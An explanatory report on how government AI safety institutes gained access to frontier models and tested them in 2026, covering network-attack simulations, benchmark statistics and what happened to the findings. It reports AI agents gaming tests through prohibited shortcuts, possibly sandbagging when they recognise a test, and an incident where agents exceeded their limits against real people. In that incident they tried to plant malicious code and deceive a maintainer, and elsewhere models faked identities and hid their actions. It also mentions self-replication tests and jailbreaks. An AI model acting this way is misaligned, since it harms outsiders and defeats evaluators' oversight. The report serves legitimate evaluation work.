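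In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists criticises an arrangement in which the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres have the advantage of not depending on developers' money. However, they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

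A White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not released the document on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and no report of its publication had appeared by early December. In December the administration met the companies that had signed its separate safety accord. The milestones it announced concerned the companies' own auditors and internal controls (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

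Test questions could help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass, so there are good reasons to keep them secret. The White House seems to have less reason to hide the length of the testing window, the list of participating companies or the rules on feedback. The order says only that agencies will share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might hand over its model without learning the result.

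### British access under strain

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI cannot compel developers to share their models, so it depends on their goodwill. That seemed to be enough for most of its existence, but in September 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Its announcement added that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and foreign partners as soon as possible, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr (*Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*).

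A likely reason is that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, as Politico reported on 24 September. A senior American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said that the White House wanted to secure American systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. Either American testers had finished with Astra by then, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

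Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a fair defence if the aim is to track progress across the field, since rival models tend to improve together, but it does not help find weaknesses specific to one model. For example, a test of Astra would not reveal a flaw in the safeguards of Mythos 5.1.

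The White House reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. The interruption probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had withheld its model before Politico's story appeared.

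Narayan, the minister for AI, confirmed the reversal the next day and credited conversations between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles III. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that, when asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

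### Why developers cooperate, and when they might stop

Developers that give institutes access get free expertise, some of it based on state secrets they could not lawfully obtain. If a safety institute finds a weakness before release, the developer can fix it before a criminal or a journalist finds it. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the American framework to work more closely with defence and civilian agencies on security, which may also help those that want to sell to the government.

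Cooperation also helps a company's reputation. The company can tell customers and legislators that government scientists examined its model, even if the scientists never said the model was safe. If it cooperates voluntarily, it can also argue that a law is unnecessary, or at least help shape any law that is passed.

Developers also grant access partly because they fear the government. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that declines risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Earlier in 2026 the Department of Commerce had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's latest models, so developers knew that an administration unhappy with them could restrict who used their products.

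These motives can weaken. Developers that cooperate to avoid a law lose that reason if legislators clearly do not intend to pass one, or pass one anyway. Developers would be more cautious about cooperating if an institute leaked information, or if a rival skipped the tests and reached the market first. The Congressional Research Service also warns that participants may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the company's own attempts to break it. Developers that have found something embarrassing have the strongest reason to avoid such questions, and institutes most need to see those developers' models.

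The British interruption had a different cause. The US government made a request of Anthropic, and refusing it would have harmed the company more than disappointing the British. There is no sign that Anthropic had quarrelled with AISI or disliked its findings. Any institute outside the United States that wants to test American models could have its access interrupted in the same way, however good its relations with the developers.

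### Is voluntary access good enough?

Voluntary access can start sooner than access required by law. AISI was testing models while legislators in most countries were still arguing over definitions. A voluntary agreement is also easier to revise than a statute when models change, but it is just as easy to abandon. One request from the White House undid in days the access AISI had spent three years building, and neither company had to break a law or a published promise to comply.

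They also argue that trust gives testers deeper access. Engineers who regard testers as colleagues will mention odd results that nobody asked about, but they will only answer an inspector's questions. Laws can require documents much more easily than candour. This seems right, but outsiders cannot see how deep the access was in a given case, and testers who rely on a company's goodwill have a reason to be lenient with it.

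The main objection is that the developer being tested sets the terms. It decides which model the institute sees, in what version and for how long, and can end the arrangement. Sanger (2026) observes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that drug companies may not approve their own medicines and that Boeing may not certify its own aircraft. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained in 2023, told Sanger that those drafting them already knew promises alone would not be enough. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic and other AI companies, so he is not a hostile outsider.

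Defenders of voluntary access can argue that AI, unlike medicines and aircraft, has no settled safety tests. Inspectors know roughly what a safe wing has to withstand, but nobody can yet say what a frontier model must do to count as safe, and governments are learning through voluntary testing. This is a good argument against asking an institute to certify models, but a weaker one against requiring developers to give it access, since governments can learn from compulsory access too.

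Legal requirements and voluntary agreements can also be combined. A law could require developers to notify the institute of each new frontier model and give it a minimum testing period with safeguards off, while leaving visible reasoning, engineers' time and internal documents to agreement. Developers would still have reasons to be helpful, but they could no longer refuse all access. Such a law would not have fully protected AISI in September 2026, because a British statute cannot stop the White House from pressuring an American company. It would have made the company's choice harder, though, because ignoring the British would also have had consequences.

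## How a government test of a model is done

Once an institute has access to a model, it has to turn a worry into a test it can score. If a minister fears that a model could help criminals break into companies, for example, evaluators first have to decide what kind of company, how well defended it is, how much the criminals already know, and what counts as breaking in. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", shows how evaluators make these decisions and how much the result depends on them.

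### From a risk to a set of tasks

After choosing a risk, evaluators write down how the harm would happen, so they know which abilities to measure. In a network attack, for example, an attacker who already has access explores the network, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine and takes control of the whole network.

For weapons, the account of harm also has to include a comparison with what people could do without the model. A model that recites a chemistry textbook adds little danger, because anybody can borrow the textbook. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) therefore defines "material uplift" as the increase in an adversary's capability beyond what other public sources, such as an ordinary web search, would provide. The framework covers weapons that could cause at least 100 casualties, so an institute worried about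 single poisonings would need a different test. It also considers how reliably the model's help leads to success across different users. To measure uplift directly, researchers have to compare people who use the model with people who don't, which is slow and expensive. Institutes often test the model alone and infer the uplift.

The evaluators then build tasks that represent the steps leading to the harm. AISI's simpler cyber tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides them into four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest suit an expert with ten or more years of it. The challenges are easy to score, but each tests only a few skills,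 whereas a real attacker has to carry out dozens of connected steps while keeping track of the whole attack.

To test that, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 machines in four sections. An AI agent, which is a model with tools that let it act by itself, starts with no passwords and tries to take over the whole network, which takes 32 steps. Testers count the steps it completes, so they learn something even from failed attempts, since an agent that stops at step 22 is much more worrying than one that stops at step 3.

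Evaluators also need to know how well people would do on the same tasks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, but nobody seems to have timed an expert on the whole attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed experts on more than a third of its shorter tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

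In a test of knowledge, the model's score is compared with that of human experts. AISI gave its chemistry and biology questions to people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience, who got 48% of the chemistry and 38% of the biology right. A model that scored 50% would have beaten these experts, but its score would look poor without their results for comparison.

### Getting the model to do its best

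A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the output so the model can generate the next command. The testers also limit the length of each attempt, usually in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones.

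*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the token limit matters. The researchers, mostly at AISI, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). On the five main benchmarks, they set the limit ten to a thousand times higher than usual. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, they allowed five million tokens instead of the usual 64,000 or so. When a model ran short of working memory, the software replaced older material with a summary. The model could also try again after submitting an answer.

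Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, mathematics and several other fields, but less on some benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher at the large limits, where they solved harder tasks. An institute that keeps testing with the same small budget may therefore miss much of the progress between generations.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on simulated attacks rose "log-linearly" with computing, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing produced roughly the same amount of extra progress. The researchers saw no point at which the gains stopped.

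No evaluator can prove that a model has done its best. McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods simple and regard their results as a lower bound. They recommend reporting a curve of performance against the amount of computing used, instead of a single score. The low end shows what a criminal with little money could do, and the high end what a well-funded attacker could do. But even the high end is not very expensive. AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

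### Inspect, the shared test software

AISI built Inspect, a toolkit it released as open-source software in 2024, so that testers would not spend much of a short testing window writing new software for each test. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the result. The solver may put a question to the model, or it may run an agent with a command line and other tools. Inspect can place the agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that should prevent its commands from doing damage outside. It also records each run so that testers can later read what the agent did.

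Testers can then change one part and keep the others, for example by running the same tasks on a new model or giving the same model ten times the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues built their scaffold in Inspect, and CAISI, the American institute, uses the toolkit too. In its 2026 tests, CAISI rebuilt an outside benchmark in Inspect and used the toolkit's standard agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting. AISI released further parts of its research software in June 2026.

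Shared software makes tests easier to repeat, but scores are comparable only if the settings also match. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and CAISI thinks this is probably due to differences in instructions, scaffolds and token limits. If several institutes use the same standard agent and it doesn't bring out a model's full abilities, their results could agree even though they all underestimate the model.

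### What ten attempts can show

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, became the first to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anthropic then supplied a newer version, and AISI reported in May that it had completed 6 of 10 attempts.

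Three successes in ten is a rate of 30%, but a model's underlying rate could differ a lot from what ten attempts happen to show. Statisticians express the uncertainty with an interval. The Wilson interval suits small numbers of attempts, and its two ends are:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

Here n is the number of attempts, p is the share that succeeded, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many experiments, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. With p = 0.6 it becomes (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31% to 83%.

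| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 30 of 100 (hypothetical) | 30% | 22% to 40% |

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, which is often all a minister needs to know. One genuine success is sufficient, and Mythos Preview had three. Even if its true success rate were only 11%, an attacker with ten tries would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once, as long as the failed attempts did not alert anyone.

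Ten attempts are much less useful for measuring the rate itself, and so for comparing two models. The newer Mythos Preview finished twice as many attempts as the older one, but the two intervals overlap widely. If both versions were equally good and finished nine of their twenty attempts between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The newer version is probably better, but the stronger evidence is that it also completed 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

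A single success should count for little when ranking models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported an initial result of 2 successes in 10 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, while AISI's later post gives 3 in 10. That one extra success would move GPT-5.5 from below the first Mythos Preview to level with it, which is too small a difference to justify changing the ranking.

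Failures are even harder to interpret. A model that fails all ten attempts might still succeed more than a quarter of the time, as the first row of the table shows. The reason for a failure matters too. The first Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so testers learned almost nothing about its skill with industrial equipment.

A hundred attempts would narrow the interval considerably. At $85 each, they would cost $8,500, which AISI could easily afford, although newer models may cost more. Time is probably scarcer than money when a developer is waiting to release a model. The largest uncertainty is how the model would perform on other networks, and more attempts on this one would not reduce it.

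AISI concluded from these results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would get past good defences. In July, it reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled.

### A chemistry test with 600 questions

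In autumn 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests and testing tools for government and industry, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. Scale had asked the institute which area of national security to start with, and the institute chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier chemistry benchmarks tended to use openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to spot. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, since the same procedure might make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale and CAISSI keep the questions out of developers' training data by not publishing them.

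Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of random error of about four percentage points either way, compared with roughly 25 points for ten attempts at a network attack.

More worryingly, the models' ratings of how risky a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

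These are Scale's own figures, and Scale has an interest in the benchmark's success because it hopes to build more benchmarks for the government. The larger problem is that the 67% score doesn't measure how much uplift a novice could get, which Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, said the team wanted to study. DualChem measures whether a model's answers are correct, while uplift depends on whether the novice could have found the same answers elsewhere and could use them in a laboratory. AISI's experts scored 48% on AISI's own chemistry questions, but those differ from DualChem's, so comparing the scores doesn't show whether the best models on DualChem outperform chemists.

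### Assessing an open-weight model

CAISI, the American institute, didn't need permission to test GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because the model's weights are public. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran them on the institute's own cloud servers. They finished about three weeks after the model's release.

A badly installed model can look less able than it is, so CAISI first repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got the same results. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings, including special instructions for mathematics problems. Without those instructions, the mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower. The instructions only told the model how to lay out its answer and state its confidence, which suggests that a tester can easily underestimate a model.

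The American models in the comparison ran with their external filters off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. CAISI did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models. The table gives some of the results as percentages, with their standard errors (a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
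|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws in browser software) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive (capture the flag) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

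CAISI combined many such tests using item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For the overall comparison, these came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. CAISI set the scale so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance with 400 more points.

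A single score for ability leaves out some of the test results, including how the gap between two models varies from test to test. GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos Preview by more than 16 points on ExploitBench but matched it, within the margins of error, on CTF-Archive.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall it was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and in cyber tasks it was about level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai, the model's developer, had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, a private test CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6. Models often score higher on public tests than on private ones because the answers to public tests get into training data, though CAISI did not establish that this had happened here.

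GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. The model refused most plainly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without a stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI recorded whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. The model was also probably better than other open-weight models at resisting hidden instructions meant to take over an agent. None of these safeguards is dependable, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

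An institute with a mandate to secure American dominance has an obvious interest in finding a Chinese model inferior, so AISI's separate test of GLM-5.2 is a useful check. AISI also found the model comparable to Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it reached only the level of Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI said it had made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

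### How a good test can still mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, but other errors can push a score in either direction. For example, models sometimes cheat. In AISI's cyber tests, five frontier models took shortcuts or prohibited actions in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 67 of 475 runs. Accepting a shortcut overstates the skill that the task was meant to measure. But a real attacker would also use an unintended opening, so throwing out every shortcut could understate the danger. Testers have to read the records of the runs and decide which shortcuts to accept. This takes far longer than counting flags.

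A test also understates the risk if the model recognises it and either behaves better than usual or deliberately does badly. It can overstate the risk if the model takes the scenario for a game, because the model may then do things it would refuse to do to real people.

Good tests also become less informative over time. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 score almost the same on the science test in CAISI's table, though Opus is clearly ahead on harder tasks. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more to real risks. This is a problem for an institute with a library of old tests, because those tests are least sensitive where models are improving.

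AISI has run into the same problem. It tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take an expert. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 was solving five of them every time. AISI could still calculate a trend only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a task length. This deliberately low limit keeps results comparable across years, but it leads to underestimates of what models can do.

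Even a fresh, well-run test differs from a real attack. The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so it overstates the danger to a company with a competent security team. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders, and AISI is building some that do. The test also understates the danger because it leaves out the help a human attacker could give. A person who could get the agent past step 22 might complete an attack that neither could manage alone. Nobody knows how far these two errors cancel out.

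### When the test reaches real people

Testing can itself do harm. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks. The developers' cyber filters were off, and the agents had live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, of which 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

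In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of harm, although it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

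AISI had opened the connection itself and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also noted that the agents had not broken out of their sandbox. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The prompt is only part of the explanation, because other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI does not know how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

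The ten runs with misbehaviour are better evidence that such behaviour can happen than of how often it does. Nine of them were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, or about one in five, but the Wilson interval assumes that the runs are independent. They were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI's test conditions also differed from those in which the public uses these models.

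The incident was still a serious failure by the testers. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents of their own that summer, but AISI exists partly to notice such improvements in models before others do.

AISI now plans to monitor cyber tests in real time, control which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and check that tasks are solvable. It will also ask METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. Tighter controls may make the tests less realistic, because a real attacker can look up anything. But AISI gave the agents internet access mainly so they could download tools, so it could avoid much of the loss of realism by putting those tools in the sandbox beforehand.

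## What happens to the findings

A safety institute can report a finding to the developer, which can fix the model, or to ministers and security agencies, who can warn the people in danger. It can also publish the finding so that outsiders can check its work, or pass it to a regulator that can give orders.

### Repairs by the developer

The developer usually hears about the findings first, because nobody else can change the model. It decides which faults to fix and writes the system card, which is released with a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. Transformer found several AISI discoveries in the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which is some evidence that developers listen. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's larger figure, dozens of vulnerabilities found before release, comes from the science department's annual report for 2025–26. Both records come from interested parties,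 since a developer wants to look careful and the department wants to show that its institute is worth the money. The counts also don't show how serious the faults were or how many the developer fixed.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes vulnerabilities in every system AISI tested. But the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Developers were evidently fixing some weaknesses, though AISI can't take all the credit because developers also have their own testers. Several hours is still not much of an obstacle to a determined expert.

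Institutes and developers have a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, because anyone could copy it. But a developer that never fixes it has an even stronger reason to keep it secret. A developer can also train the model to refuse the testers' exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness, and the institute would discover this only by testing again.

According to Senator Ted Budd's reading of the June executive order, the director of the NSA decides when to share the US government's assessments with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026, in a letter to two White House officials). The NSA collects intelligence by breaking into other people's computers, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a useful flaw secret.

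### Warnings to ministers

Ministers can act on a finding without the developer's agreement. In April 2026 AISI showed that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a long network attack by itself. By the middle of the month, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis had warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that AI models could increasingly do work that once required rare expertise. Kendall told reporters that other governments also wanted to learn from the test (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which can turn a finding into technical advice for the organisations at risk.

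Ministers decide what to do with such a warning, and they may do nothing. They have other problems, and it is easy to put off acting on a finding about what a model might do next year. When Burnham was about to take office in the summer of 2026, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team was not ignoring AI but did not see it as a priority. By the end of November, the new prime minister was telling MPs that AI had brought the world to a tipping point.

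### The letter of 29 November 2026

The letter he cited came from the AI Security Institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. According to a detailed summary by the business publication Inc. Russia, they warned that developers using AI to build their next models could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. At the extreme, this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one without human help, and that one designs the next.

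The directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on figures from developers. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing almost six eight-hour days' worth of work by AI agents every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a new model developed entirely without people.

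These figures show that AI is doing far more of the work, but not how much faster the research is going. A twelvefold increase in agents' work speeds up research much less if most of that work is routine, or if the agents spend their time waiting for a person to decide what to try next. AISI acknowledged that many of the figures were the developers' own internal estimates. It also said that shortages of computing power and new training data, and models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress.

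De Zoete and Burnikell's argument does not require full automation. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, developers will have to use other models to check the work, and any errors those models miss could carry over into the next generation of models. AISI saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. This claim is more secure than the forecast about speed because it concerns the existing evidence, which AISI is well placed to judge.

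The letter also shows a gap in the institute's work. Developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some. An institute that gets access shortly before release would therefore see the most important models late or not at all. Signs of recursive self-improvement might become available only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, summarising a Politico report.

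Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He also proposed four international "guardrails": human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. These are to form the basis of the Manchester Compact, the agreement he wants from the G20 in 2027. Downing Street said AISI would publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to Inc. Russia, AISI is drafting voluntary standards for monitoring frontier models, disclosing automated research and managing risk. None of these steps places a legal duty on developers.

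It is hard to say how much of this AISI's letter caused. Burnham had telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. The previous week, a cyber-attack that he believed was AI-assisted had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. The letter probably put on record advice that he had already heard and was ready to take. On the day the letter came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Nothing suggests that the letter prompted the delay.

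### What the public learns

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's first public overview of two years of testing, covered capabilities as well as safeguards. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier, and more than 40% of hour-long software tasks, up from 5% in 2023. Between 2023 and 2025, their success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves to other machines rose from 5% to 60%. Some models could also deliberately underperform when testers told them to, but AISI had no evidence that any had spontaneously tried to underperform or copy themselves.

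AISI presented the report as evidence for decision-makers, not policy advice. This kept the institute out of political arguments but left readers to work out what should change in response to a rise from 5% to 60%.

Published findings also go out of date quickly. The reassurance about spontaneous behaviour lasted less than a year. By August 2026, Eastern Eye was reporting that models in AISI's tests had created fake identities and hidden their actions without being told to. Annual reports can describe trends but come out too slowly to warn anyone about a particular model.

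In Britain, ministers have a large say in which findings are published, and Parliament is supposed to check them. In July 2026, one parliamentary committee asked AISI for help with its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce, and waited almost two months for a reply, according to its letter on the UK Parliament website. AISI then offered to meet during the recess, when the members would be away. This may just have been poor administration, but MPs cannot ask about unpublished findings if they cannot meet the people who produced them.

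### Regulators

The British government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that AISI's findings would inform the existing regulators, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. A financial regulator that learned of a new kind of attack could, for example, order banks to prepare for it, but AISI cannot make the regulator act. This arrangement fails if a confidentiality agreement with the developer keeps the details from the regulator, or if nobody at the regulator understands them. It also fails if the only good remedy is to change the model, which most sector regulators cannot order.

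The EU AI Office both assesses models and enforces the law, so it does not have to hand its findings to another body. The US Department of Commerce might have avoided this hand-over too, since it houses the American testing centre and administers export controls, the legal limits on supplying technology to foreigners. But when it used those controls against a frontier developer in 2026, its testers had little to do with the decision.

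### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The centre, then still called CAISI, was short of leadership. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer described Burns as a highly respected former Anthropic researcher and attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

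Fall was in charge when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Officials reportedly briefed him on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have tested a model days before it went offline. He also held technical meetings with Anthropic. But the Department of Commerce made the decision only formally. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI's tests appear to have had little effect either way.

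The centre had an equally marginal role when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it. The June executive order does not authorise compulsory approval of new models, so the delay presumably depended on OpenAI's willingness to wait. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July the administration was negotiating voluntary standards for releases. These might at least provide a procedure for the next such decision.

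It was reasonable for politicians to make these decisions, because export controls affect allies, trade and rival companies, and a laboratory has no special skill in weighing those effects. But whoever makes such decisions should first know what the model can do. If Transformer's account is right, the administration had some of the best testers in Washington but mostly argued about the decisions without involving them.

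### The halt to publication

In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that Budd cited, linked the move to growing concern about national security.

There are serious reasons to keep findings secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a network would help people who want to do the same. Results can also reveal classified knowledge, since a list of the weapons questions a model got right would show which answers are right. A foreign intelligence service would learn from the results which model was most worth stealing. And developers may let testers see more if they know nothing embarrassing will be published.

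Budd, a Republican, accepted much of this when he wrote to the White House on 26 June. He praised the NSA's expertise and warned about foreign theft of American technology. But he asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on its work. CAISI had also shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and had found security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped businesses avoid them.

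CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, after the halt, so the administration evidently allowed at least one exception. If the government publishes only assessments of foreign models, Americans will learn about the faults of Chinese models but not those of the American models that most of them use.

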